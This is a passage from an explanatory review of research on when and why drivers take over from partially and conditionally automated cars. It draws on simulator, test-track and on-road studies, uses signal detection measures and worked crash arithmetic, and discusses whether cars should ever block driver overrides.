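The right-hand column overstates how often people intervened. Participants began each scene driving by hand and chose when to switch the automation on. The researchers counted an unnecessary takeover whenever the automation was off in a scene it could handle, even if the participant had never switched it on. In the first scene, an empty straight motorway, 34 of the 38 participants were counted as taking over unnecessarily, almost half of the first session's total. Many of them were probably not yet used to switching the automation on.

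A correct decision to take over did not guarantee a safe outcome either. In the first session, the tutor group had 20 collisions but missed only 13 needed takeovers, so at least seven collisions must have happened in scenes where the participant had not wrongly relied on the automation, presumably while driving by hand.

### Separating perception from readiness

The number of errors a driver makes depends both on how well the driver can tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones and on how ready the driver is to act when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each scene gives the driver some evidence that the automation will fail. Dangerous scenes give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, and a harmless scene can give more than a dangerous one. The driver takes over whenever the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off.

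Suppose a driver sees 40 scenes, 20 of which need a takeover, and takes over in 18 of those and in 6 of the other 20. The hit rate H is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9, and the false-alarm rate F is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52. The two measures are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8

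c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2 = −(1.28 − 0.52) ÷ 2 = −0.38

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from dangerous and from harmless scenes. A driver who guesses scores 0. The bias, c, measures where the driver's cut-off lies. It is 0 halfway between the two averages, and negative when the driver leans towards intervening. Another driver takes over in 14 of the 20 dangerous scenes and 2 of the 20 harmless ones. This driver also makes eight errors and has a d′ of 1.8, but has a c of +0.38. The two drivers tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones equally well, but the second is more reluctant to intervene.

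Applying these formulas to the pooled counts from Boelhouwer and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the tutor had two different effects. In the first session, while the tutor was running, d′ was about 1.5 for the tutor group and 0.8 for the brochure group. The tutor group was better at telling the scenes apart, as expected, since the tutor was reminding them of the relevant limits. Two weeks later, d′ was about 2.1 in both groups, but c was −0.64 for the tutor group and −0.05 for the brochure group. By then, the tutor group was no better than the brochure group at recognising when the car would fail, but was more willing to switch the automation off, so it missed fewer dangerous scenes and took over in more harmless ones.

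These figures are rough, because each third-session group had only 11 people. One more missed takeover in the tutor group would lower its d′ to 1.9. Pooling the data also hides differences between individuals. The tutor group made more errors, 17 against 13, but it did better when errors are weighted by harm. In the earlier braking example, a missed failure does 80 units of avoidable harm and a needless brake does 2. With those values, the tutor group's four fewer misses avoid 320 units of harm, and its eight extra unnecessary takeovers add 16.

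### When failures are rare

Half the scenes in these experiments needed a takeover, far more than on any road where people could use the automation at all. The rarer failures are, the less often a driver's suspicion is right. In the invented example, 18 of the driver's 24 interventions, or 75 percent, were needed. Suppose the same driver, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, travels on a road where 1 scene in 1,000 needs action. In 100,000 scenes, the driver would take over in 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 29,970 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of 30,060 interventions, about 0.3 percent, would be needed.

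If the driver is more reluctant to intervene, a higher percentage of the interventions are needed, but the driver misses more failures. Raising the cut-off until the false-alarm rate is 1 percent lowers the hit rate to about 30 percent at the same d′. About 3 percent of interventions are then needed, and the driver misses 70 of the 100 failures.

The best cut-off therefore depends on how common failures are and how much harm each error does. In an experiment where half the scenes are dangerous and every error counts the same, the ideal c is 0. If a missed failure is instead 40 times as harmful as a needless brake, as in the braking example, the ideal c for a driver with a d′ of 1.8 falls to about −2.0. That driver should brake in 87 percent of the harmless scenes, and would score very badly if errors were simply counted. With the same harms but only 1 dangerous scene in 1,000, the ideal c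 rises to about +1.8.

Real drivers presumably adjust somewhat to how often danger occurs. Someone who met 999 harmless scenes for every dangerous one would surely not keep taking over in 30 percent of the harmless ones, so the 0.3 percent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. This adjustment also makes it risky to apply a false-alarm rate from the laboratory to the road, because participants who have just seen the car fail in half the scenes have good reason to be suspicious of the next one.

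### Scoring decisions by gains and losses

Zhang, Hong and colleagues, who ran the experiments described earlier in which drivers were told the car's accuracy, tried to weight each kind of error separately. They compare Actual Achieved Gain (AAG), the value of what a driver chose, with Optimal Perceived Gain (OPG), the value of the best available choices.

The values come from the survey of 315 people described earlier. Zero on its scale meant no gain or loss, as when the automation is running normally. The ends of the scale stood for extremes such as saving or costing a life, or saving or losing a great deal of time. Respondents rated each combination of what the car suggested and what the driver did, on the assumption that the car was right, for three tasks: avoiding a collision, overtaking and choosing a route. In simplified notation, the achieved gain over a series of decisions is:

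AAG = Σ [p × G + (1 − p) × G′]

Here p is the car's stated accuracy and G is the average rating of the driver's choice if the car's suggestion is right. G′ is the rating of the same choice if the suggestion is wrong, taken from the case where the car suggested the opposite. The optimum is the largest value that the same sum can reach:

OPG = max Σ [p × G + (1 − p) × G′]

The formula, as printed by Zhang and colleagues, takes the maximum over both the car's suggestions and the driver's decisions. The driver controls only the decisions, so it makes sense to read the formula with the suggestions held fixed.

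For example, suppose a car that is right 90 percent of the time suggests that no avoiding action is needed. Using the average ratings, carrying on scores 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10, and avoiding anyway scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78. If the car suggests avoiding, then avoiding scores 5.04. A driver who gets one suggestion of each kind and avoids both times has an AAG of 5.8 against an OPG of 7.1, a shortfall of 18 percent. If the car is right only 60 percent of the time and suggests carrying on, then carrying on scores 0.08 and avoiding scores 2.38, so the driver should ignore the suggestion.

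This is essentially the expected-cost rule, but uses ratings instead of harms. The score depends on the odds at the time of the decision, so a driver can score well even if the choice turns out badly.

In the two experiments described earlier, people came closest to the optimum when they had no time limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that achieved gain approaches the optimum when people have more than 3.5 seconds, but they did not test a 3.5-second limit. That figure is the average time people took when the display froze and waited for them to choose. The experiment without a limit also used different people and averaged over three levels of accuracy, while the experiment with limits used only 90 percent. The results show that decisions get worse as the limit shrinks from 2.5 seconds to half a second, but not when extra time stops helping.

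With less time, people followed the car's suggestion more often in the collision task, but chose the cautious option more often in the overtaking and route-choice tasks. Having less time therefore doesn't always make people intervene more.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an "intervention study", in which the intervention was an alarm from the car, not an action by the driver. Eight people made 12 decisions under each of three conditions. They achieved 29.0 percent of the optimal gain without an alarm, 40.5 percent when three beeps preceded every suggestion, and 79.0 percent when the beeps sounded only in the kinds of cases where people had chosen badly before.

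The improvement is large, but the baseline looks unreliable. The eight people achieved 29 percent of the optimum over a mixture of time limits. In the larger experiment, people achieved about 51 percent with half a second to decide and no alarm, and they did better with more time. The different mix of trials could explain some of this difference, but with only eight people, chance could also explain much of it.

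In all of these experiments, the car announced the task, stated its own accuracy and suggested an answer, and the participant pressed one of two keys. Participants did not have to notice a problem for themselves, as drivers usually do at Level 2.

### What makes drivers readier to take over

Drivers may be more willing to intervene when it takes less effort. In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues tested this in a Stanford simulator. In their first experiment, 40 adults rode in a car that drove itself for about 12 minutes. The car stayed exactly in the middle of the lane for half of them, and for the rest it weaved within the lane four times, for ten seconds each time. Everyone could switch the automation off with a button. Half the people in each group could also correct the car by gripping the wheel, and the automation resumed as soon as they let go.

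Among drivers whose car weaved, 9 of the 10 who could make small corrections intervened at least once, compared with 5 of the 10 who could only take over fully. The difference is at the edge of statistical significance, but a plausible explanation is that drivers didn't find the weaving bad enough to justify switching the automation off, as they said themselves. One called it "bearable because it still stayed between the lines". Four of the five who intervened without the correction feature first tried gripping the wheel, which had no effect.

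The car never left its lane, so none of these interventions was needed under a crash criterion, but all were warranted under the preference criterion, including those that half the drivers in the takeover-only group never made. A count of interventions in such a car would partly measure how convenient its controls are.

Mok and colleagues counted interventions only during the weaving because they reasoned that perfect driving left nothing to correct. The comparison therefore gives no false-alarm rate for perfect driving. It does show a drawback of perfect driving, since 8 of those 20 participants closed their eyes for more than a second at a time, while nobody in the weaving car did.

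In a second experiment, every car weaved, and 13 of 20 high-school drivers intervened but only 6 of 20 drivers aged 60 and over. The older drivers noticed the weaving, but many trusted the car anyway. On a five-point scale, they rated its driving 3.65 and their own 2.80, partly because the simulator was hard to steer. Their reluctance to intervene may have been sensible if they really did steer worse than the car.

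Risk also seems to make people readier to take over, though the recent evidence is from Level 3. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people, most with little or no experience of automated driving, rode twice along the same 33 kilometres of simulated motorway and were free to watch YouTube. The first drive was sunny and the automation was highly reliable. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. The researchers also told participants that half their pay depended on their driving performance in the second drive, although everyone received the full amount.

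The average number of manual takeovers rose from 1.32 in the first drive to 3.32 in the second. Trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale, and the share of time spent looking at the video fell from 42 to 27 percent. These figures show that drivers respond to risk. Ebinger and colleagues' conclusion that they respond appropriately is harder to support, because the slight swerves were not critical in themselves and the researchers did not label any takeovers as needed or unnecessary.

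The rain, the swerves and the money all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Everyone also drove the low-risk route first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would have worked against their result, because trust usually grows with use, and that seems fair. Even on the low-risk route, in good weather and with a car that was working well, people took over about once every 25 kilometres.

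In a third drive the car failed more seriously, swerving into the next lane twice for about 20 seconds each time. Trust immediately fell by about a third, whether the failures came early or late, and then recovered. Participants watched the road more as soon as the failures started and less again as soon as they ended, so a single bad episode may only briefly affect how closely people supervise.

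Repeated exposure also matters, but the kind of experience seems to matter more than the amount. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people complete five 25-minute simulated city drives in a Level 2 car, each a day or two apart. For 22 of them, the automation handled everything. For the other 23, it reached its limits five times in every drive and issued a takeover request four seconds before each switch-off. Late in the last drive, after almost two hours of driving, the automation failed without warning in both groups. The car did not respond to a sign lowering the speed limit to 10 km/h and kept heading for a construction barrier 50 metres beyond the sign.

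| | No earlier limits | Five limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Had not intervened by the sign | 19 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
| Of these, minimum TTC below 1.5 s | 8 | 4 |
| Collisions | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had met the limits reacted significantly faster and trusted the car less, even though five warnings per drive could have taught them to wait for a warning. Nkusi and colleagues recommend that cars warn too often rather than too seldom. However, they did not assign drivers to the two groups at random. They recruited the groups about six months apart, and 64 percent of the first group had taken part in simulator studies before, compared with 35 percent of the second.

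These results leave open whether drivers who had met the limits became better at recognising failures or just quicker to take over whatever the car was doing. Nkusi and colleagues analysed trust, gaze and the response to the failure, but not how often each group switched the automation off in scenes it could handle. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or c from signal detection theory. The study's reaction-time measure also gives negative values to drivers who intervened before reaching the sign, so a driver who braked for no good reason just before it would count as exceptionally fast.

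### Whether the labels are right

Experimenters can fix the right answer by programming the car to match it, but a driver may still have good reason to choose differently. In the second session of Boelhouwer and colleagues' follow-up, 20 of 38 people had the automation off at a junction with priority signs, although the car could handle the junction. Two weeks later, 10 of 22 did the same. Several explained that the buildings stood too close to the junction and might block the cameras' view. In the first session, they had met a junction where houses did block the car's view and taking over was correct.

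These participants had learned a real limit and applied it to a scene that looked similar. From the driver's seat, they could not check what the cameras could see. Their takeovers were labelled unnecessary, but many were probably justified by what the drivers could reasonably believe. Ten of the third session's 22 unnecessary takeovers happened at this junction.

Yes-or-no labels also assume that the car either always handles a given scene or always fails in it. A real system might handle a certain junction nine times out of ten. Neither label fits that junction, and a driver who brakes there every time may be acting sensibly even though the braking usually proves unnecessary.

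The instructions to participants also differ. Before every scene, Boelhouwer and colleagues reminded people to use the automation only when they thought it could cope, which encourages them to look for problems. Mok and colleagues told people that they were helping to train the car and should let it do most of the driving. Nkusi and colleagues asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible and turn it off only for comfort or safety. These differences may partly explain why people took over more often in some studies than in others.

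Participants in a simulator also can't get hurt. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would approve a takeover experiment in a real car without extreme precautions, such as using balloons as obstacles. They also cite Farber, who argued in 1999, in response to an early simulator study, that there is no rational basis for assuming participants are as alert as drivers in a real automated car would be. Ebinger and colleagues threatened participants with losing half their pay, which is a modest substitute for the risk of a crash.

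The safety of simulator and video studies could raise or lower takeover rates. Participants who face no danger may leave the automation on to see what happens. But they may also take over needlessly more often, because in a simulator no real driver behind them has to brake, and in a video study they only have to press a button.

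## Experiments in which drivers interrupt a correct manoeuvre

Automation sometimes has to brake hard or swerve to avoid a crash, and a driver alarmed by this may take over while the car is still dealing with the hazard. Researchers have recreated this situation in experiments where the car handles a hazard correctly and nobody asks the driver to do anything. They record who intervenes and what happens next. Any intervention is unnecessary by design, and it can cause a crash that the car would have avoided.

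Most of these experiments imitate Level 3 cars, so their intervention rates don't apply directly to Level 2. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road can probably intervene sooner and with a better idea of the traffic, but also has more reason to intervene. The findings on how interventions go wrong apply better to Level 2, because those failures depend mostly on braking distances, surrounding traffic and the moment when the driver takes over.

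### How often drivers step in

Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022), in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, ran two simulator studies with 100 participants in total. They first let people experience more or less reliable automation, to raise or lower their trust. The car then braked very hard, at different time headways (the time gap to the vehicle ahead) and using different shares of the tyres' grip. Drivers were more likely to take over when their trust was low and the headway short. How much grip the braking used made a difference only in combination with those two factors. Drivers took over in between 15.7 and 25.5 percent of cases when another car cut in, and some of these takeovers led to collisions, according to Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*

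*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes a 2021 simulator experiment in Munich that found much higher rates. The experiment tested minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring a car to a safe stop when the automation cannot continue the trip. The 56 participants rode at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway while doing a task on a tablet. With a stranded car 200 metres ahead, a voice announced that their car would stop in its lane or move onto the hard shoulder. Although the researchers had told them that they did not need to act, participants intervened in 25 of the 56 stops in the lane and 23 of the 56 moves to the shoulder, and 36 people intervened at least once.

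In Britten and colleagues' experiment on a test track in Virginia, 2 of the 34 drivers with usable video intervened, one during braking and one during a swerve, and both did so safely. An experimenter drove the car from the back seat. Participants knew this person had a second set of controls, but the researchers had described these as a backup for the automation. At about 72 km/h, the car ahead moved aside or braked to reveal a cardboard box, and the test car braked or steered around it at roughly 3 metres per second squared.

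The fourth experiment involved no emergency. At the Japan Automobile Research Institute, 23 of its own researchers rode in a simulated Level 3 car along a two-lane street where a stopped vehicle blocked their lane. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, varied the position of the stopped vehicle, the oncoming traffic and whether another car was in front. If the gap in the oncoming traffic was long enough, the automation pulled out and passed. Otherwise, it stopped and waited. Participants took over in 57 of 276 passes, and oncoming traffic made the clearest difference:

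| Gap between oncoming cars | Driver took over |
|---|---|
| About 400 m | 8 of 92 (9%) |
| About 266 m | 34 of 92 (37%) |
| About 33 m | 15 of 92 (16%) |

Drivers intervened most often when the right decision was least obvious. Two cars approaching each other at 40 km/h each close a gap of 266 metres in 12 seconds, which is enough time for a brisk pass but not for the automation's slower one. Some participants doubted that the system had detected the distant car, and others found it too cautious.

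Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers took over because the automation's driving seemed unsafe to them, and not to do something the system classified as unsafe. That is hard to reconcile with the scenes in the middle row of the table, where the system classified an immediate pass as hazardous and drivers who took over completed the manoeuvre significantly faster than the automation did. Impatience probably explains some of these takeovers. Participants also disagreed with the car far more often than they took over, because in another 108 passes they said they had wanted to intervene but did not.

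### Why the rates differ so much

| Experiment | What the car did | How often drivers intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, simulator | Braked very hard | 15.7–25.5% of manoeuvres |
| Karakaya, simulator | Announced a stop, then stopped | 43% of manoeuvres, 64% of people |
| Britten and colleagues, test track | Braked or swerved moderately | 6% of people, one manoeuvre each |
| Muslim and colleagues, simulator | Waited for a gap or passed at once | 21% of manoeuvres |

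The rates differ partly because interventions were counted differently. The Munich figure of 64 percent is for people who had two chances to intervene, and the rate for a single manoeuvre was 43 percent. Any pressure on a pedal counted as an intervention in Munich, whereas on the Virginia track only switching the automation off did. Eleven of the 34 drivers on the Virginia track reached for the steering wheel, and counting them would have raised the rate there from 6 to 32 percent.

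Britten and colleagues suggest that drivers intervene less when a manoeuvre is milder. They put the headway to the box at 1.5 seconds when the manoeuvre began, compared with 0.05 to 0.31 seconds in Becker and colleagues' experiments. Their own figures, a distance of 78 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, imply a headway of 3.9 seconds, which would make the difference even bigger.

But mildness can't be the whole explanation. The Munich car had room to stop by braking at only about 2 metres per second squared, yet its drivers intervened the most. Karakaya cites a study of emergency stops in urban traffic in which the car braked at 10 metres per second squared, less than a second before impact, and nobody intervened, but those drivers had almost no time to. The Munich drivers had about 9 seconds before they would have reached the stranded car, and they heard a voice announce a plan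 they could object to.

Disagreement with the car's strategy made up 67 percent of the reasons drivers gave for intervening, and distrust of the automation only 13 percent. In an earlier survey, Karakaya showed 49 people videos of similar manoeuvres. With the car in the right-hand lane, 51 percent thought moving left was safest, 37 percent chose moving right, and only 12 percent chose stopping in the lane. A high intervention rate can therefore mean that the car did something drivers wouldn't have done, even if they believed the car could do it safely.

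Drivers' expectations also matter. The Virginia drivers had spent about two hours with the automation on public roads. The researchers then told them that the track laps would let them experience all the manoeuvres the system could perform, so a sudden swerve can't have been a complete surprise. Britten and colleagues take the lack of interventions as a sign of trust, but they did not measure trust, and 12 of the 34 drivers, none of whom intervened, were looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre. Becker and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that trust matters, because they deliberately varied it.

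It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from using a real car, since the safety of a simulator could raise or lower the rate. The track result is also imprecise. With 2 interventions among 34 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 20 percent, which overlaps the lower end of Becker and colleagues' range.

### How an intervention makes things worse

Some of the evidence on harm comes from experiments that required drivers to take over. These experiments measure how well people drive after taking over mid-manoeuvre, but not how often they would choose to. In *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control* (Roche, Becker and Thüring, 2022), 60 people in a simulator experienced eight double lane changes, in which the car swerves around an obstacle and back again. A sound signalled when to take over. They reacted very fast, but braked and steered more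 than necessary, which increased the risk of leaving the lane or colliding. Britten and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod, in which drivers who had to take over during automated braking overreacted in a similar way, braking too strongly or changing lanes unnecessarily.

These results may overstate the harm from voluntary interventions, because they include drivers who would not have chosen to intervene. Drivers who do choose to intervene may be better prepared. Both drivers who intervened on the Virginia track had been looking at the road ahead.

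Braking too hard mainly endangers the vehicle behind. Suppose an automated car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops in 78 metres. A driver following 40 metres behind at the same speed reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and stops 28 metres short of the automated car. If the person in the automated car intervenes and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 39 metres. The follower still needs 90 metres to stop but now has only 79, and hits the automated car at about 40 km/h.

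A takeover can also weaken braking when the car needs to brake hard. Suppose another car cuts in 8 metres ahead and the automated car is closing on it at 10 metres per second. If the automation brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the cars reach the same speed with just under a metre between them. But if the driver takes over after half a second, braking may lapse for two-tenths of a second while the driver's foot builds up pressure. Even if the driver then brakes as hard as the automation did, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 9 km/h. This may be why Becker and colleagues found more rear-end collisions in manoeuvres that used more of the tyres' grip, since these leave less room for error during the handover.

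Interrupting a steering manoeuvre adds the problem of timing. In a double lane change, the car steers out and then back. A driver who takes the wheel halfway through, when the car is already moving sideways, must begin the return at the right moment and by the right amount. If the driver steers too far or corrects too late, the car crosses the next lane. One Munich participant crossed two lanes and came within about 20 centimetres of the guardrail.

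The worst outcomes in Munich came when drivers swerved without checking properly. Nearly everyone who intervened moved left to pass the stranded car, into a lane where traffic was approaching from behind at 108 km/h. No one hit the stranded car, but four people collided with the approaching traffic. A driver who looks up from a tablet sees the obstacle in front first and may focus only on getting round it. Based on video of the experiments, Karakaya thought that some drivers had turned towards the mirror and still missed the traffic. The 2018 collision between a Waymo test car and a motorcycle also followed a takeover and a lane change.

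The same action can be harmless in other settings. The Virginia driver who interrupted the braking manoeuvre also steered into the next lane to get around the box, but no vehicle was approaching from behind on the closed track. In the Japanese experiment, drivers who took over generally moved sideways faster than the automation, but their lateral acceleration stayed within the normal range.

The Munich car's manoeuvre may also not always have been the correct one. Stopping in a motorway lane avoids the obstacle but blocks the traffic behind. Karakaya later put 35 people in the position of the drivers behind. They coped worst when an automated car stopped in its lane, better when it swerved to the left, which was meant to imitate a driver's intervention, and best when it stopped on the hard shoulder. Overriding a stop in the lane could therefore be better for the traffic behind if the lane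 to the left is clear.

The Munich participants who let the car stop also faced danger afterwards, because they had to drive on by hand. Most pulled out into the middle lane from a standstill, even when they could have passed the obstacle slowly on the shoulder. A fair comparison would count the risk of rejoining traffic against the automated stop, but the collision figures for interventions don't include it.

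### Evidence that accumulates, and the traffic behind

An intervention can do harm without causing a crash, by making following cars slow down. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, the source of the evidence model mentioned earlier, also simulates what happens behind a driver who takes over. In the model, the driver's evidence against the automation changes at each time step of a tenth of a second:

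E(t) = E(t − 1) + d × U(t) + α × ε(t)

E is the accumulated evidence, and d is how quickly this driver accumulates it. U measures how differently the car is driving from how the driver would. The last term adds random variation, with ε as the noise and α, set at 0.1, controlling its size. The driver takes over when E exceeds a personal threshold. U is a weighted sum of three things, each rescaled so that they can be added:

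U = w₁ × difference in gap + w₂ × difference in relative speed + w₃ × expected lateness

The weights add up to 1. The first two terms compare the automated car's position and speed with those the driver would have chosen behind the same vehicle. The third is how much later than planned the driver will arrive if the car keeps its current speed.

Suppose a driver starts at 5, with a threshold of 50 and a d of 1. If U stays at 0.3, each step adds 0.3 and, ignoring noise, the driver takes over after 15 seconds. If the car drives more like the driver would and U is 0.1, the driver takes over after 45 seconds. A driver who distrusts automation from the outset would start closer to the threshold.

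Only the noise in this equation can lower the evidence, E. If the car keeps driving even slightly differently from how the driver would, E will eventually reach the threshold, however safely the car drives. That seems unrealistic, because people often get used to how a car drives over a long trip. The model also has no term for danger, so it can't be used to distinguish needed interventions from unnecessary ones.

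The researchers fitted the model to simulator drives of about three minutes. Participants first drove by hand, then with an aggressive and a conservative style of automation, which they could switch on and off with a button. They took over in 34 of 48 automated drives, 19 with the conservative style and 15 with the aggressive one. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Participants lost part of a cash bonus if they arrived late, so they had a reason unrelated to safety to take over from a slow car.

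In the examples the researchers plotted, the car slowed sharply just after the driver took over and then fell behind the position it would have had under automation. Some of this may be due to the controls, since the car will slow down by itself if a driver switches the automation off with a button before putting a foot on the accelerator.

The researchers simulated the effect on traffic further back. They placed five cars behind the automated one, moving according to models of human driving, and ran 3,000 simulations with and without the takeovers. They measured disturbance by how far each car's speed strayed from a steady 26.2 metres per second. Takeovers increased the disturbance in the first car, and it then grew faster from one follower to the next because human drivers tend to overcorrect. If each follower slowed by 20 percent more than the car in front, a drop of 2 metres per second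 would become 5 by the fifth follower. In dense traffic, that can cause a stop-and-go wave and a risk of rear-end collisions. Nobody measured such a wave on a road, so the size of the effect in real traffic is unknown.

The researchers propose making the car drive more as its driver would. They trained a controller to reduce both U and the disturbance to other cars. In 2,000 simulations, it led to over 12 percent fewer interventions than the simulator's original controller and over 30 percent fewer than one fitted to data from real automated vehicles. No real drivers have tried the controller yet, and the simulated drivers took over according to the same accumulation model used to train it. The test therefore shows that the controller works if that model is accurate.

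### Limiting what the driver can do

If interrupting a correct manoeuvre is dangerous, a car could ignore the driver's inputs until the manoeuvre is over. The Munich experiment tested a partial version of this. For half of the 56 participants, the brake and accelerator stopped working during the manoeuvre. The steering wheel still worked, but only against strong resistance, because the researchers did not want drivers to mistake an unresponsive wheel for a fault.

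| | Controls working | Pedals blocked, steering stiff |
|---|---|---|
| People who intervened at least once | 20 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Interventions in total | 27 | 21 |
| Collisions | 1 | 3 |

Blocking the pedals didn't significantly reduce the number of people who tried to intervene. Several of them still forced the wheel round and entered a lane of faster traffic, unable to accelerate or brake. The difference between one collision and three could easily be chance, but changing lanes this way is clearly dangerous. Karakaya concludes that blocking has to cover both the pedals and the steering. Blocking the steering would require a steer-by-wire system, in which no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the road wheels.

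The experiment therefore did not test complete blocking, and a simulator would not have revealed much about it. If researchers program the automation never to fail and the driver cannot intervene, there will be no collisions.

A second Munich experiment aimed to improve drivers' interventions rather than prevent them. It gave 36 people a head-up display that marked the obstacle and the car's planned path. In one version, the display also showed which lanes were free and recommended what to do. About 73 percent of participants still intervened at least once, and the extra information did not change that, but it did change how they intervened. When the middle lane was occupied, the share of intervening drivers who went left anyway fell from 70 to 21 percent, and more of them stopped on the hard shoulder. Collisions happened with both versions, but less often with the recommendations.

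Karakaya combines these findings in a proposed procedure for motorways. If the lane to the left is free, the car announces its plan, recommends moving left and gives the driver 5 seconds to take over. After that, it blocks the controls if it can and stops. If the lane is occupied, the car blocks the controls immediately or, if it can't, tells the driver that the lane is occupied and recommends a safer action. The procedure assumes that the car can still detect obstacles, lane markings and other vehicles.

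UN Regulation No 157, the international approval rules for automated lane keeping, takes a more permissive approach. The original version applied to Level 3 systems at up to 60 km/h on highways with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, as Souman, van Weperen and van Dam (2021) describe in *An overview of standards and evaluation criteria*. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. Under the 2023 text, which Karakaya summarises, a driver can switch the system off before or during a minimal risk manoeuvre in three ways:

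- by steering with more than a set force for more than a set time
- by holding the wheel while braking or accelerating
- by holding the wheel while the system detects that the driver is attentive

These conditions filter out some accidental or panicked inputs. A knock against the wheel is too brief to switch the system off, and a stab at the brake with no hand on the wheel is not enough by itself. The regulation also lets the system block an input that it detects is about to cause a collision. That exception could have stopped the Munich drivers from steering into the middle lane, but only if the car had detected the vehicles coming up behind. It would do less to prevent unnecessary interventions that slow traffic without putting anyone in immediate danger.

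### The case for always letting drivers override

Other authorities disagree about when a car may prevent its driver from taking over. Roche and colleagues state that the law requires drivers to be able to take over from automation at any time. According to Karakaya, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute likewise says that drivers can always override continuous driving automation. SAE's definitions allow designers of Level 4 and 5 systems to prevent a takeover to reduce the risk of a crash, but those systems do not depend on a driver as a fallback.

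The strongest reason to let drivers override the automation is that it can be wrong without detecting it. The German testing organisation DEKRA simulated this with a car that participants believed was highly automated, but which a safety driver in the passenger seat controlled with a joystick. After some uneventful driving, the car began to drift with no warning, which DEKRA calls a "silent error". A car with a real fault of this kind would not detect that its path was dangerous. If it also blocked the steering wheel, the only person who could correct the error would be unable to do so.

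Whether blocking driver interventions saves lives overall depends on how often the car is right when a driver tries to stop it. In the Munich group with working controls, 1 of 27 unnecessary interventions caused a collision. If that rate holds, and if drivers who step in when the manoeuvre is wrong prevent a crash 7 times out of 10, blocking prevents more crashes than it causes only when the car is right in at least 95 percent of attempted interventions. If unnecessary interventions caused three times as many crashes, 86 percent would be enough.

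A single collision is a weak basis for that estimate, and the 7 in 10 is invented. But the calculation shows that the relevant reliability figure is the one for cases where drivers object. A manoeuvre that works 99 percent of the time overall could work less than 95 percent of the time in those cases, because drivers don't object at random.

Telling drivers that the car will cope carries its own risk. Karakaya describes a simulator study by Ichinose and colleagues in which drivers had to take over before a construction site. Half of them had been told that the car could bring itself to a safe stop, although in this case it could not. Three of these 14 drivers crashed, compared with 1 of the 14 who had not been told this. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but the risk is serious for any car that protects its manoeuvres from driver intervention in some situations and needs the driver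 to take over in others.

The case for keeping the override is stronger still at Level 2, where the driver has to catch what the car misses. Britten and colleagues cite two studies in which some drivers supervising partial automation hit an object with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so even drivers who are free to intervene don't always do so in time. If the car blocked only inputs about to cause a collision it could detect, such as a swerve into an occupied lane, these drivers could still brake for what it had missed. Tesla's reported design for automatic collision evasion goes further, giving way only to forceful steering and so resisting the driver whether or not the input is dangerous.

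## Recordings of takeovers on public roads

Researchers who study everyday takeovers on public roads have to infer why the driver took over from a record of what the car and the driver did. Nobody has decided in advance when the driver should take over. The record usually combines video of the road with data from the car's internal network, such as speed, pedal use, steering angle and whether the automation is on. Some studies add radar, satellite positioning or a camera facing the driver.

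Researchers infer the reason for a takeover largely from what happens next. If a driver takes over and leaves the motorway ten seconds later, the exit was probably the reason. If the driver brakes and then carries on in the same lane, the reason could be a car ahead, a bump in the road, a wish to go slower, or something the cameras didn't record.

### Sorting takeovers by purpose and by movement

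An early example came from the Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which records people driving partially automated cars in daily life. In 2021 Gershon and colleagues reported on 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free highway system, for a month. They counted 5,343 transfers of control over more than 35,000 kilometres, and the car started fewer than 1 percent of them, according to Automotive News' *MIT study sheds light* (2021).

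*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) describes how Gershon and colleagues labelled 428 complete disengagements by hand. They sorted the takeovers into three kinds. A strategic takeover serves the trip as a whole, as when a driver takes control for a long stretch before an exit. A manoeuvre takeover serves a single action, such as passing a slower car. A control takeover is a small adjustment in response to other drivers. Gershon told Automotive News that she had expected people to keep the automation on until they left the highway. Instead, they repeatedly took control and gave it back, almost never because they perceived a risk.

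The purpose of a takeover doesn't show whether it was necessary. Super Cruise could not change lanes at the time, so a driver who wanted to overtake had to take over, but could safely have stayed behind the slower car. A control takeover could be an attempt to avoid a car that the automation had missed, or a nervous touch of the brake. The labels are also guesses about what drivers were thinking. Schwager and colleagues point out that the MIT recordings contain no statements from the drivers to check the labels against, so they asked their own participants to record a reason after each intervention.

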